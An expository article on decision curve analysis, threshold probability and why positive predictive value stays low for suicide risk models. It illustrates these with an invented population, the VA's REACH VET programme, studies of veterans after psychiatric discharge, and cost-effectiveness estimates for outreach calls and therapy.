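# Decision curve analysis and net benefit for risk models with a low positive predictive value

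## Risk scores, cutoffs and the decision to contact someone

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 as a method for judging whether a risk model's predictions are worth acting on. A risk model is a formula or algorithm that gives each person a probability of a stated event within a stated time, such as a heart attack within ten years or a suicide attempt within one. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg recall in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (2019) that the usual accuracy statistics did not directly measure clinical value, and that a full decision analysis was too unwieldy for routine research. The standard teaching examples come from cancer medicine, where a tenth to a half of the patients have the disease and the decision may be whether to take a biopsy or how extensively to operate.

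Suicide attempts are much rarer than that. A health system can run a risk model over all its patients' records once a year, list the people at highest risk and have someone telephone each of them. It has to decide whether to make these calls, given that nearly everyone on the list would get through the year without an attempt, with or without a call.

Since 2017, the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) has used a programme called REACH VET to choose which patients to contact about suicide risk. It estimates every patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days and picks out the 0.1% with the highest scores. Coordinators at each VA facility pass the names to clinicians, who review the treatment plan, get in touch and offer more care. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, recomputed the scores for five months of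 2018. In an average month the model scored about 6.28 million patients and picked out 6,276. Of those, 3.4 (0.054%) died by suicide within 30 days, and about 325 (5.2%) either died by suicide or made a non-fatal attempt. Patients outside the top 0.1% accounted for 98.1% of the suicides and 85.5% of attempts and deaths combined.

The programme was already running in 2018, so it may have prevented some events among the people it reached, though Harris and colleagues think this distorted the figures only slightly. The figures also describe an older model. According to the news report *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the VA launched REACH VET 2.0 in 2025 and added military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors.

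### An invented population of 100,000

This example uses invented, round numbers to make the arithmetic easier to follow. Of 100,000 patients, 200 will have the event within a year if nobody intervenes, so the base rate (the share of the population that will have the event in the stated time) is 0.2%. A risk model sorts the patients into three groups.

| Predicted risk | People | Events within a year |
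|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,000 | 30 |
| 0.5% | 4,000 | 20 |
| about 0.16% | 95,000 | 150 |
| All | 100,000 | 200 |

The base rate is plausible for suicide attempts. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues simulated US primary care with 175 attempts per 100,000 people a year. In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) reported a yearly rate of 474 suicide attempts and deaths per 100,000 VA patients in 2021.

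The unrealistic part of the example is the model's perfect calibration. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the event rates observed among people who received those predictions. In *Assessing the performance of prediction models*, Steyerberg, Vickers and colleagues (2010) ask whether close to x of 100 patients with a predicted risk of x% have the outcome. In the example the match is exact, so 30 of the 1,000 people with a predicted risk of 3% have the event.

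To act on the scores, the health system needs a cutoff. Everyone with a predicted risk at or above the cutoff is flagged, and a flag sets off outreach, which can be anything from a telephone call to a course of therapy. With the cutoff at 0.5%, the model flags the top two groups, 5,000 people in all, and every patient then falls into one of four classes:

- 50 true positives: flagged, and heading for the event.
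- 4,950 false positives: flagged, but not heading for it.
- 150 false negatives: heading for the event, but not flagged.
- 94,850 true negatives: neither.

Sensitivity is the share of future cases that the model flags, here 50 of 200, or 25%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 94,850 of 99,800, or about 95%. Both are calculated within groups defined by outcome, which nobody knows on the day of the prediction. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who go on to have the event, here 50 of 5,000, or 1%. A nurse with a call list would care about the PPV, which stays low for an event this rare even when specificity is high. For a more common condition, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates an ovarian tumour model with a specificity of only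 64% at the usual cutoff but a PPV of 72%, in a group of women of whom nearly half had cancer.

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The invented model has an AUC of about 0.60, which is poor, because three-quarters of the cases share the lowest prediction with 94,850 non-cases. Real models rank people more finely. OxSATS, which estimates the risk of death by suicide in the year after a hospital visit for self-harm, reached 0.77 when its developers tested it on new patients.

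The AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, so it does not measure calibration. If every prediction in the table were divided by ten, the order of the patients would not change and the AUC would still be 0.60. But the highest score would be 0.3%, so a cutoff of 0.5% would flag nobody.

### Where the cutoff comes from

Sensitivity, specificity and PPV describe a model at a particular cutoff. Raise the cutoff in the invented population to 3% and the model flags only the top 1,000. PPV triples to 3%, specificity rises to 99% and sensitivity drops to 15%. The model itself is the same. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, complain that critics of suicide prediction lean on these cutoff-dependent figures as though they were fixed properties of the models. (Fazel helped to develop OxSATS, so this is a defence by an interested party, but the arithmetic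 is on their side.)

Seyedsalehi and Fazel also object to sorting people into "high risk" and "low risk" because the labels throw information away. In the invented example, a cutoff of 0.5% puts people at 3% and people at 0.5% on the same list, though the first group's risk is six times that of the second. But someone still has to decide whether to call each person, which requires a cutoff, and Seyedsalehi and Fazel accept that guidelines may sometimes need one.

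Health systems set the cutoff in different ways. The VA flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk, whatever that risk is. Its developers chose that group because its suicide rate was 30 times the rate among all patients. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with about 4.6 million members, uses a score when patients book a first mental health appointment. Hsin, Papini and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting and Preventing Suicide at Entry to Mental Health Care* that the clinician carries out a suicide risk assessment at the visit if a patient is flagged, and that staff make two extra attempts at contact if the patient does not turn up. To set the cutoff, managers estimated the workload that each possible cutoff would create and read through the cases that a lower one would add.

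Van Calster and colleagues argue that a cutoff should follow from the medical consequences of the four outcomes (true and false positives, true and false negatives). This requires judging how much worse it is to miss a case than to contact someone needlessly. Setting the cutoff by rank, such as the top 0.1%, leaves that question unanswered. Kaiser's case reviews come closer because managers must look at the particular people a lower cutoff would add, but they still weigh the two errors informally.

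Contacting a patient unnecessarily can also do harm. Hsin and colleagues asked 11 clinician managers to imagine offering help to a patient who had no intention of self-harm. All of them said the offer could damage the relationship with the patient if it did not match what the patient had come for. Some worried that a digital app might stir up thoughts of self-harm without enough support at hand, or that frequent calls might keep a patient from learning to tolerate distress. An ordinary outpatient visit raised the fewest concerns. A hypothetical case put to 11 managers can't show how large these harms are, but it does suggest that the harm from a false positive depends heavily on the kind of outreach.

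### Worth deploying, compared with what?

A model has to be judged against some other way of deciding whom to contact. Two alternatives that need no model are contacting everyone and contacting no one, which the literature calls "treat all" and "treat none". Vickers and colleagues hold that a model must beat both to justify its use. The table shows both alternatives, the invented model at its two cutoffs, and a rough figure for clinicians' own judgement, which is explained below.

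| Policy | People contacted | Future cases reached | Unnecessary contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, cutoff 3% | 1,000 | 30 | 970 |
| Model, cutoff 0.5% | 5,000 | 50 | 4,950 |
| Clinicians' judgement | about 15,000 | 62 | about 15,000 |
| Contact everyone | 100,000 | 200 | 99,800 |

Each row reaches more cases than the one above it and makes more unnecessary contacts, so counting alone cannot pick a winner.

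"Contact no one" means that nobody gets a call because of a score. Meerwijk and colleagues point out that suicidal patients outside the VA's top 0.1% still receive the care that its clinical guideline sets out, and a model's contribution is whatever it adds to that care. Whether a model should mainly be compared with "contact everyone" or "contact no one" depends on current practice and on the resources each contact takes. In the example that Vickers and colleagues use, urologists routinely biopsy every man with a raised result on a prostate blood test, so a model has to improve on biopsying everyone. For suicide prevention, the usual starting point is "contact no one", at least while outreach takes a clinician's time. If outreach were a posted letter, writing to all 100,000 would be a real option.

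The other option is to let clinicians decide whom to contact. A 2019 meta-analysis by Woodford and colleagues, summarised in *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score*, estimated that clinicians' predictions of self-harm had a sensitivity of 0.31 and a specificity of 0.85. In the invented population, clinicians would therefore reach 62 cases among about 15,000 contacts, a PPV of about 0.4%, as shown in the clinicians' row. With the same number of contacts, the health system could reach slightly more cases, about 66, by contacting the model's 5,000 people and 10,000 others chosen at random.

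That comparison is only illustrative, because the model is made up and the clinicians in the meta-analysis were judging self-harm in populations unlike this one. But it puts the objection to false positives in proportion, since clinicians produce them too. There is even less evidence on how well clinicians predict deaths. One study in the same summary found their predictions no better than chance (AUC 0.55, confidence interval 0.36 to 0.73).

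Accuracy figures alone can't settle the matter either. Van Calster and colleagues state that there is no AUC above which a model counts as useful. Steyerberg and colleagues give the example of men treated with chemotherapy for metastatic testicular cancer, who often have a mass left over. Removing it helps only if it still contains tumour. A model for predicting that had an AUC of 0.82 among 544 men. With the cutoff at 20%, it would have spared 79 of them the operation, 64 who had no tumour and 15 who did. A 20% cutoff implies that missing one tumour is as bad as four needless operations, so the 15 missed tumours offset 60 of the 64 needless operations avoided, and the model was barely better than operating on everyone. Steyerberg and colleagues add that a model with an AUC of 0.6, like the invented one, may be useful if the benefits and harms of acting are nearly balanced for many of the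 people it scores.

Whether a risk model is worth using also depends on what the health system does after flagging someone. Ross and colleagues simulated two kinds of outreach for people at high predicted risk of suicide. They assumed that safety planning with follow-up calls cost $96 a person per year and cut the risk of an attempt by 17%, and that cognitive behavioural therapy cost $1,088 and cut it by 53%. With specificity fixed at 95%, a model needed a sensitivity of at least 17.0% for the calls to be cost-effective and at least 35.7% for the therapy. On those estimates, the invented model's sensitivity of 25% would be high enough to justify the calls but not the therapy, although the uncertainty ranges around both requirements include 25%.

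## Why a rare outcome keeps the positive predictive value low

With the cutoff at 0.5%, the invented model has a PPV of only 1% despite a specificity of 95%. There are only 200 cases, but the model wrongly flags 5% of the 99,800 non-cases, which is almost 5,000 people. Even if it caught every case, it would still produce about 25 false positives for each one.

### From sensitivity and specificity to PPV

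Bayes' rule turns the probability that a case gets a flag (the sensitivity) into the probability that a person with a flag is a case (the PPV). Take N people and call the base rate b. Then N × b people are future cases, and the model flags N × b × sensitivity of them. The other N × (1 − b) people are non-cases, and the model flags N × (1 − b) × (1 − specificity) of them by mistake. PPV is the first number of flags divided by the sum of both. N cancels, which leaves:

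PPV = (b × sensitivity) / (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × (1 − specificity))

The same rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event:

odds of the PPV = odds of the base rate × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

The fraction at the end is the positive likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the model is to flag a case than a non-case. It is about 5 for the invented model. The base rate of 0.2% is odds of 1 to 499. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of about 1 to 99, which is a PPV of 1%.

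The next table starts from the invented model and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 25% | 95% | 1.0% |
| Perfect sensitivity | 0.2% | 100% | 95% | 3.9% |
| Higher specificity | 0.2% | 25% | 99% | 4.8% |
| Very high specificity | 0.2% | 25% | 99.9% | 33% |
| Event ten times as common | 2% | 25% | 95% | 9.3% |
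| Event a hundred times as common | 20% | 25% | 95% | 56% |

Even perfect sensitivity would only quadruple the PPV, because the 4,950 false positives would remain. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would increase the PPV slightly more, though it looks like a much smaller improvement. The base rate affects the PPV as much as either of these, but modellers cannot change it.

The best-known version of this arithmetic comes from Alex Pokorny, who studied 4,800 consecutive admissions to a Veterans Administration hospital's psychiatric service in *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983). As Carter, Milner and colleagues (2017) recount in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, he applied a hypothetical test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity at his own unit's suicide rate of 500 per 100,000 a year. Among 100,000 such patients, the test would flag 495 of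 the 500 who die by suicide and 1% of the other 99,500, or 995 people. The PPV is therefore 495 out of 1,490, or 33%. With 50% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which Pokorny thought more realistic, it drops to about 2%.

His real predictions did about as badly. He rated 803 of the patients as high risk. *Pokorny's complaint*, a later commentary, reports that 30 of them (3.7%) died by suicide in the next five years, compared with 37 (0.9%) of the 3,997 others. The sensitivity was therefore 45% and the specificity 84%. The PPV exceeded 2% only because he followed the patients for five years, over which the base rate was 1.4%.

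Rosen (1954) had made this point nearly thirty years earlier in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, using suicide as an example of a limit that applies to predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen (1955) discussed the base rate ("antecedent probability") for psychological tests in general in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*.

### PPV as an average of predicted risks

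The PPV of a calibrated model can also be calculated without sensitivity or specificity, as the average predicted risk of the people it flags. Because the model's predicted risks match the event rates, the expected number of cases among those people is the sum of their predicted risks. Dividing that sum by the number of people flagged gives the PPV.

In the invented population, 1,000 people at 3% and 4,000 at 0.5% have an average risk of 1%, which is the PPV. Everyone on the list is at or above the cutoff, so the PPV of a calibrated model can't be below it. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (2026) checks calibration with the same comparison, between the event rate among people above a cutoff and their average predicted risk.

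A PPV of 1% can mean that the model correctly estimated an average risk of 1% for the people it flagged, in which case about 99 of every 100 would get through the year without an attempt. The term "false positive" obscures this because it suggests that those 99 were safe and wrongly flagged. *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?* found that, among Norwegian adolescents, false positives at one survey were 3 to 7 times as likely as true negatives to report a first suicide attempt at a later one, depending on the cutoff.

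Poor calibration is a separate problem from a low PPV, and the PPV doesn't measure it. If the calibrated model's predictions for the invented population were all multiplied by ten, the top two groups would have predicted risks of 30% and 5%. With the cutoff raised to 5%, the model would flag the same 5,000 people and the PPV would still be 1%, but their average predicted risk would be 10%.

A model with a low PPV can still have a high AUC. Suppose another model gives one high score to 5,000 people, including all 200 future cases, and one low score to everyone else. Its AUC is about 0.98 and its PPV is 4%. A high PPV doesn't guarantee a high AUC either. If 60% of a group will have the event and a coin toss decides who is flagged, the AUC is 0.5 and the PPV is 60%.

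### One model, many PPVs

US veterans who have just left a psychiatric ward have a high risk of suicide. In *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020) studied 391,018 admissions from 2010 to 2013. Within twelve months of discharge, 771 veterans had died by suicide. Some had been admitted more than once, so 1,195 admissions, about 0.3%, preceded a suicide. The researchers combined many machine-learning algorithms into one prediction, trained it on the earlier 70% of the cases and tested it on the rest. The version trained on twelve-month outcomes also did best at every shorter horizon, with AUCs between 0.74 and 0.82.

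Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models*, studied 414,043 hospital stays that ended between 2017 and mid-2019. They trained a transformer, a neural network that processes each patient's record as a sequence of events over time. Its inputs included social factors, such as housing problems, that software had extracted from clinicians' notes. They tested the model on the most recent 126,800 discharges.

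The table shows what happens when each model flags the 5% of discharges with the highest predicted risk.

| Follow-up after discharge | 2020 model: sensitivity | 2020 model: PPV | 2025 model: sensitivity | 2025 model: PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 24.1% | 0.12% | 41.3% | 0.19% |
| 1 month | 32.2% | 0.3% | 36.7% | 0.39% |
| 3 months | 26.9% | 0.5% | 34.0% | 0.82% |
| 6 months | 26.4% | 0.9% | 45.3% | 1.63% |
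| 12 months | 22.4% | 1.2% | – | – |

The newer model has the higher PPV at every horizon they share, and at six months its PPV is nearly double. The two groups tested their models on different years, so this is not a head-to-head comparison. The 2025 figures are also inconsistent. Yang and colleagues report an AUC of only 0.64 for suicide within 180 days, but their sensitivities at 5% and 10%, together with their report that the top 20% of discharges held 91% of the suicides, require an AUC of at least 0.83. The sensitivities and PPVs do agree with each other and with the base rate, but the size of the improvement is uncertain until someone explains the discrepancy.

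The PPV rises with longer follow-up, even though the flagged people are nearly the same, because more of them die by suicide in a year than in a week. For the 2020 model, the PPV increases tenfold between one week and twelve months, while the AUC falls from 0.79 to 0.74.

Suicide is rarer over shorter periods, which makes short-term prediction look hopeless. *Suicide risk assessment: clinical implications of the unpredictability of suicidal behavior* (2026) models this by holding sensitivity and specificity fixed and shortening the follow-up after discharge. It finds about 77 false positives per correct prediction over a year, and 4,600 or more over a single day.

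The PPV over one week can be low even when the week is dangerous, because there is little time for the outcome to occur. Kessler and colleagues also calculated the PPV per 100 patient-years, which allows for the shorter time at risk. The top 5% had 6.1 suicides per 100 patient-years in the first week and 1.2 over the whole year. Close attention in the week after discharge covers the most dangerous time, even though almost everyone who receives it would have survived the week without it.

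**Size of the flagged group.** There is a shortcut for working out the effect of a longer or shorter list:

PPV = sensitivity × base rate / share of people flagged

Flagging more people raises sensitivity and lowers the PPV. When the 2020 model flagged the 5% of people with the highest predicted risk, that group included 22.4% of those who died by suicide within twelve months, and the PPV was 1.2%. Flagging the top 20% gave a sensitivity of 55.3% and a PPV of 0.8%, and flagging the top 60% gave a sensitivity of 90.3% and a PPV of 0.4%. Flagging everyone would lower the PPV to the base rate, which was 0.28% in the test data.

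The positive predictive value depends on which event is counted. Yang and colleagues also looked at other outcomes among the patients their suicide model flagged. At 90% specificity, 0.3% of the flagged patients died by suicide within 30 days, 2.0% made an attempt and 33.2% had suicidal ideation.

The same contrast appears between models built to predict different outcomes. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists two large US models for patients who had seen a mental health specialist, both with 90 days of follow-up. The model that predicted deaths had a PPV of 0.3%, while the one that predicted death or self-harm had a PPV of 5.3% despite a lower likelihood ratio (8.9 against 11.0).

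In most populations the risk of death by suicide is below 1%, as Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) note in *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction*. Spittal and colleagues calculated the PPV that a model with a given likelihood ratio would have in groups with different base rates over a year. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the PPV would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population, 4.8% for suicide after discharge from a psychiatric ward and 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm. In that last group, it would be 66% for repeated self-harm.

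Those figures hold only if the likelihood ratio stays the same from one group to the next, and it often drops. In *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction*, Kitchen, Belouali and colleagues (2026) built models from the records of 1.65 million patients in Maryland. In the hospital data the AUC was 0.91 overall but only 0.74 among patients with an earlier psychiatric admission, probably because those patients are more alike. A higher base rate can still raise the PPV when the likelihood ratio drops. Yang and colleagues found a PPV of 9.9% among veterans with a previous suicide attempt, compared with 1.6% for all discharges, even though sensitivity fell to 33.3%. Those results imply that about 1.6% of the veterans with a previous attempt died by suicide, roughly nine times the rate for all discharges.

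### How much a better model could add

Carter and Spittal (2018), in *Suicide Risk Assessment*, use Pokorny's example to argue that low prevalence puts an "absolute statistical ceiling" on PPV, whatever the prediction method. This is too strong, because the 33% PPV in that example depends on the test's false positives as well as the base rate. The imaginary test flags 1% of non-cases. If it flagged only 0.1%, the PPV would be 83%, and if it flagged none, the PPV would be 100% for any event, however rare.

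Because sensitivity can't exceed 100%, PPV can't exceed the base rate divided by the share of people flagged. For the veterans in the 2020 test data, that maximum is 0.28% divided by 5%, or 5.6% over twelve months. Over one week it is about 0.5%. Even a perfect model that had to flag 5% of patients would include thousands of people who were not going to die. The 2020 model's PPV of 1.2% was about a fifth of the 5.6% maximum. To go beyond 5.6%, a health system would have to flag fewer people.

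A model for US Army soldiers came closer to its limit. According to *The Army Study to Assess Risk and Resilience in Servicemembers (Army STARRS)*, 52.9% of the suicides in the year after psychiatric discharge followed the 5% of hospital stays with the highest predicted risk. The suicide rate in that group was about 3.8 per 100 person-years. The model was based on only 68 suicides, and the Army's records held many more predictors than the veterans' system has, so its performance is an optimistic guide to what other health systems could achieve.

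Meta-analyses have found low PPVs for suicide prediction. Carter and colleagues pooled 70 studies of questionnaires, biological tests and statistical scales, and found a PPV of 5.5% for suicide and 26.3% for self-harm. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) found a PPV of 2.8% for suicide in 36 cohort studies, even though it excluded studies that tested existing scales on new patients, and that exclusion would usually favour the models. Spittal and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of machine-learning models and estimated PPVs of 6% for suicide, 17% for self-harm in cohort studies and 9% for the two combined.

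Ranking the methods by these averages would be misleading, because each average depends on the base rates of the samples behind it. The 6% for machine learning applies to a population in which 0.7% of people die by suicide. Two of the twelve estimates in that group come from Danish studies that kept the people who died by suicide but only a sample of everyone else, so suicides made up about 5% of the data. That probably raises the pooled base rate, and the PPV with it. In the largest US cohorts on the same list, several models of suicide within 90 days had a PPV of 0.3%.

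A PPV can also look good when a tool is no better than chance. Among the self-harm studies that Carter and colleagues rated as high quality, the pooled PPV was 16.1%. An earlier meta-analysis found that 16.3% of patients treated in hospital for self-harm repeat it within a year. If that base rate applies to the pooled studies, the scales did no better than picking patients at random. The 2020 veterans' model had a PPV of only 1.2%, but it flagged a group with about four times the average risk.

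Machine learning has not clearly changed this. Corke and colleagues compared the odds of suicide in high-risk and lower-risk groups and found a pooled odds ratio of 11.6 for machine-learning models, 7.7 for all models and 4.7 for clinicians' judgement. The differences were not statistically significant. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (2025), a systematic review, identified five models that performed well on new patients. Such models can still have a low PPV, as the invented model with an AUC of 0.98 does.

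Current models are far from a high PPV. For suicide after psychiatric discharge, with a base rate of 0.5% a year, a model needs a likelihood ratio of 199 for half the people it flags to be future cases. The pooled ratio for machine-learning models of suicide is 9.9. At a sensitivity of 45%, about the pooled figure, a model would need a specificity of nearly 99.8% to reach 199. Kessler and colleagues expect further work to improve their model, but not dramatically unless someone discovers a critical biomarker.

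For now, choosing whom to score raises the PPV more than changing the algorithm does. About 1% of VA patients enter a psychiatric ward each year, and they account for nearly 12% of VA suicides in the following twelve months, so limiting the model to them raises the base rate about twelvefold. Kessler and colleagues estimate that the tenth of these inpatients at highest predicted risk, about 0.1% of all VA patients, account for roughly 4% of VA suicides, twice the share in the equally large group that REACH VET flags. The comparison is rough because REACH VET predicts over 30 days and their model over twelve months. A model for inpatients also cannot flag the patients who account for the other 88% of suicides.

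## Threshold probability and the cost of an unnecessary contact

A PPV of 1% means 99 unnecessary contacts for every case reached. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the harm of an unnecessary contact compares with the benefit of reaching a case. Decision curve analysis expresses this comparison as the threshold probability (t), the risk at which the expected benefit of contacting a person equals the expected harm.

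### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a person's risk is p. If the person is a future case, contact does a net good B compared with no contact. If not, contact does harm H, which covers wasted staff time as well as any distress. Nobody knows in advance which it will be, so the calculation weights each by its probability:

expected gain from contact = p × B − (1 − p) × H

The gain is positive when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × B gives the condition for contacting someone:

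p / (1 − p) > H / B

The left side is the odds of the event. At the threshold the two sides are equal:

t / (1 − t) = H / B, and so t = H / (H + B)

If reaching one case does as much good as 99 unnecessary contacts do harm, H/B is 1/99 and t is 1%.

Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this rule in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who might not have the disease. They defined B as the difference in outcome between treating and not treating a patient with the disease, and H as the difference for a patient without it, according to *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018). Pauker and Kassirer's follow-up, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), covered the case where the doctor can order a test first, with one threshold for testing and a higher one for treating without a test.

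A test or a risk model helps only if its result can move someone across the treatment threshold. A volume from the National Academies Press describes an exercise test that leaves the probability of disease at 98% if the result is abnormal and 76% if it is normal. A doctor who treats anyone above 50% would treat the patient either way. In the invented population, a score that raises a patient's estimated risk from the base rate of 0.2% to 0.5% does not change the decision if t is 1%.

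In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) estimate that 95% of women with a missed ovarian cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is detected. The benefit of detection, B, is therefore 95 − 15 = 80. An unnecessary operation causes severe complications in 5% of women, so the harm, H, is 5 and the threshold, t, is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

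The formula can also be used to find the values behind a cutoff, as with the 20% cutoff in the testicular cancer example. In the invented population, a cutoff of 3% implies that one case reached is worth about 32 unnecessary contacts, and a cutoff of 0.5% implies 199. The VA's top-0.1% rule also implies such a ratio, but the ratio changes if the patients become sicker or healthier.

### The threshold for outreach

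B is hard to judge directly for outreach, because a telephone call prevents only some of the attempts that would otherwise happen. It is easier to split it into parts. Let c be the cost and burden of one contact, r the relative risk reduction (the fraction by which contact lowers a person's risk) and L the value of one event avoided. Contacting someone with risk p lowers that risk by p × r, which is worth p × r × L. The contact costs c whether or not the person is a future case. It is worthwhile when p × r × L exceeds c, so:

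t = c / (r × L)

This is the same threshold as before, with H = c and B = r × L − c.

Vickers and colleagues apply this reasoning to a preventive drug that gives 1% of patients a serious side effect, as bad as the heart attack it is meant to prevent. The threshold is 10% if the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 10%, and 5% if it cuts the risk by 20%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues apply this calculation to rivaroxaban, which prevents blood clots from recurring but can cause bleeding. In a trial, it cut recurrences by 81.2% and added 4.8 percentage points to the risk of major bleeding. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the threshold is 4.8% / 0.812, or 5.9%. They also show that including the 7.1% recurrence rate in the value of treatment counts the risk of a clot twice and produces a threshold of 83%. The equivalent mistake in outreach would be to multiply L by the base rate when p already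 includes the risk.

The risk and the benefit must also cover the same period. If outreach protects people for a year but the model predicts events over only 30 days, the 30-day risk understates what a call could prevent, and a threshold worked out for one-year risks would be too high for this model.

### How accurate a model must be to pay for outreach

Ross and colleagues estimated thresholds for suicide prevention by simulating US adults who have a primary care doctor. The simulated people had an average age of 49, and the model followed them in yearly steps for the rest of their lives. The model divided them into 1,000 equal groups by true risk. The yearly risk of a suicide attempt was 0.008% in the bottom 90% of the population and 15.4% in the top 1%. About 8.8% of attempts were fatal.

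The researchers set the sensitivity and specificity directly, rather than testing a particular risk model, and compared the results with usual care. Everyone flagged had an in-person evaluation costing $76, based on the price of a short primary care appointment. The health system then offered either safety planning with an average of 3.7 follow-up calls ($96 a person, 17% lower risk of an attempt) or about 12 sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy ($1,088, 53% lower risk).

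The researchers assumed that the benefit lasted 12 months. They counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost the health system at most $150,000 per quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), a year of life weighted by the quality of health during it.

With a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 95%, the same as the invented model's, the calls reduced attempts from 174 to 168 per 100,000 people a year and deaths from 15.3 to 14.8. Therapy reduced attempts to 156 and deaths to 13.8. The calls cost $107,000 per QALY, within the limit, and therapy cost $221,000.

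To meet the limit, the calls needed a PPV of 0.8% for suicide attempts and the therapy needed 1.7%. For deaths, they needed 0.07% and 0.2% (0.15% before rounding). The lower figures for deaths are equally strict, because 8.8% of attempts are fatal, so a group with a 0.8% risk of an attempt has a 0.07% risk of death. A cutoff chosen for a model that predicts deaths would be far too low for one that predicts attempts.

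### Testing the formula against the simulation

Ross and colleagues do not use the formula c/(rL), but their inputs are enough to test it. The following calculation is not part of their study.

The average cost of flagging one person, c, is the $76 evaluation plus the cost of outreach for those who accept it. In the simulation, 99.4% were assumed to accept calls and 89.9% to accept therapy, so c is about $171 for calls and $1,054 for therapy. Allowing for the people who decline, r is 0.169 for calls and 0.476 for therapy. With the required PPVs, the formula gives a value per avoided attempt, L, of about $128,000 for calls and $134,000 for therapy. The two values should agree, because an avoided attempt is worth the same however it was prevented.

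The table uses $130,000 for both and compares the formula with the PPVs that the simulation required when the researchers changed one input at a time.

| Change to the inputs | Calls: formula | Calls: simulation | Therapy: formula | Therapy: simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78% | 0.79% | 1.70% | 1.65% |
| Effect halved | 1.56% | 1.60% | 3.40% | 3.37% |
| Effect raised by half | 0.52% | 0.52% | 1.13% | 1.07% |
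| Only 50% accept | 1.12% | 1.16% | 1.80% | 1.80% |
| Outreach cost halved | 0.56% | 0.57% | 0.91% | 0.89% |
| Outreach cost raised by half | 1.00% | 1.01% | 2.49% | 2.41% |
| Base rate halved | 0.78% | 0.77% | 1.70% | 1.60% |
| Base rate doubled | 0.78% | 0.81% | 1.70% | 1.70% |

The formula stays within 7% of the simulation throughout. Halving the effect doubles the required PPV. The required PPV is proportional to the total cost of a contact, so raising the price of the calls by half increases it by only 28%, because the $76 evaluation stays the same.

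The base rate hardly affects the PPV needed to justify the calls, as the formula predicts, but it does affect how hard that PPV is to reach. With the base rate halved, a model with 95% specificity needs a sensitivity of 34%, twice the 17% needed at the original base rate.

The effect of outreach is the least certain input. The estimates of r come from trials among people who had mostly sought emergency care, often after an attempt, so they may not apply to people whom a model identifies in primary care. Even for the patients in the trials, the 95% confidence interval for follow-up calls runs from a 29% to a 3% reduction in attempts, which gives a threshold between about 0.5% and 4.4%.

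The limit of $150,000 per QALY is also a choice. At $50,000, the calls would need a sensitivity of at least 57%, which corresponds to a PPV of roughly 2.5%.

A flagged group's PPV can be high enough to justify the calls even when many of its members are below the threshold probability t, because PPV is an average over everyone flagged. With the cutoff at 0.5%, the invented model has a PPV of 1%, above the 0.78% threshold, but 4,000 of the 5,000 people flagged have a predicted risk of only 0.5%. On the figures above, each call costs $171 and brings about $110 of benefit for a person at 0.5% risk, compared with about $659 for one of the 1,000 people at 3%. Calling all 5,000 yields a net gain of about $241,000, while calling only the 1,000 at higher risk yields about $488,000.

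The choice of cutoff also affects whether therapy is justified. At a cutoff of 0.5%, the model's PPV is 1%, below the required 1.7%. At a cutoff of 3%, its PPV is 3%, well above it.

### What counts as a cost

The $76 and $96 in the simulation are payments for staff time. A contact can have other costs, including some that fall on the patient. Ross and colleagues left out harms such as stigma and side benefits such as relief from depression because they had no data on them from primary care. They did estimate the value of patients' lost working time, at $16 for the evaluation, $20 for the calls and $385 for the therapy. Counting this time raises c, but the same analysis also counted the earnings lost when people die or are injured, which raises L by more, so a model needed less accuracy.

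Staff time is easy to underestimate. *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 clinicians and 10 administrators at three US health systems. At one of them, HealthPartners, case managers telephoned patients whose modelled risk was in the top 2.5%. All but one of the people interviewed there said the biggest obstacle was reaching patients, and one case manager reached only about half. The simulation's acceptance rate of 99.4% comes from a trial among military personnel. If half the patients never answer, the threshold for calls is closer to 1.2% than 0.8%.

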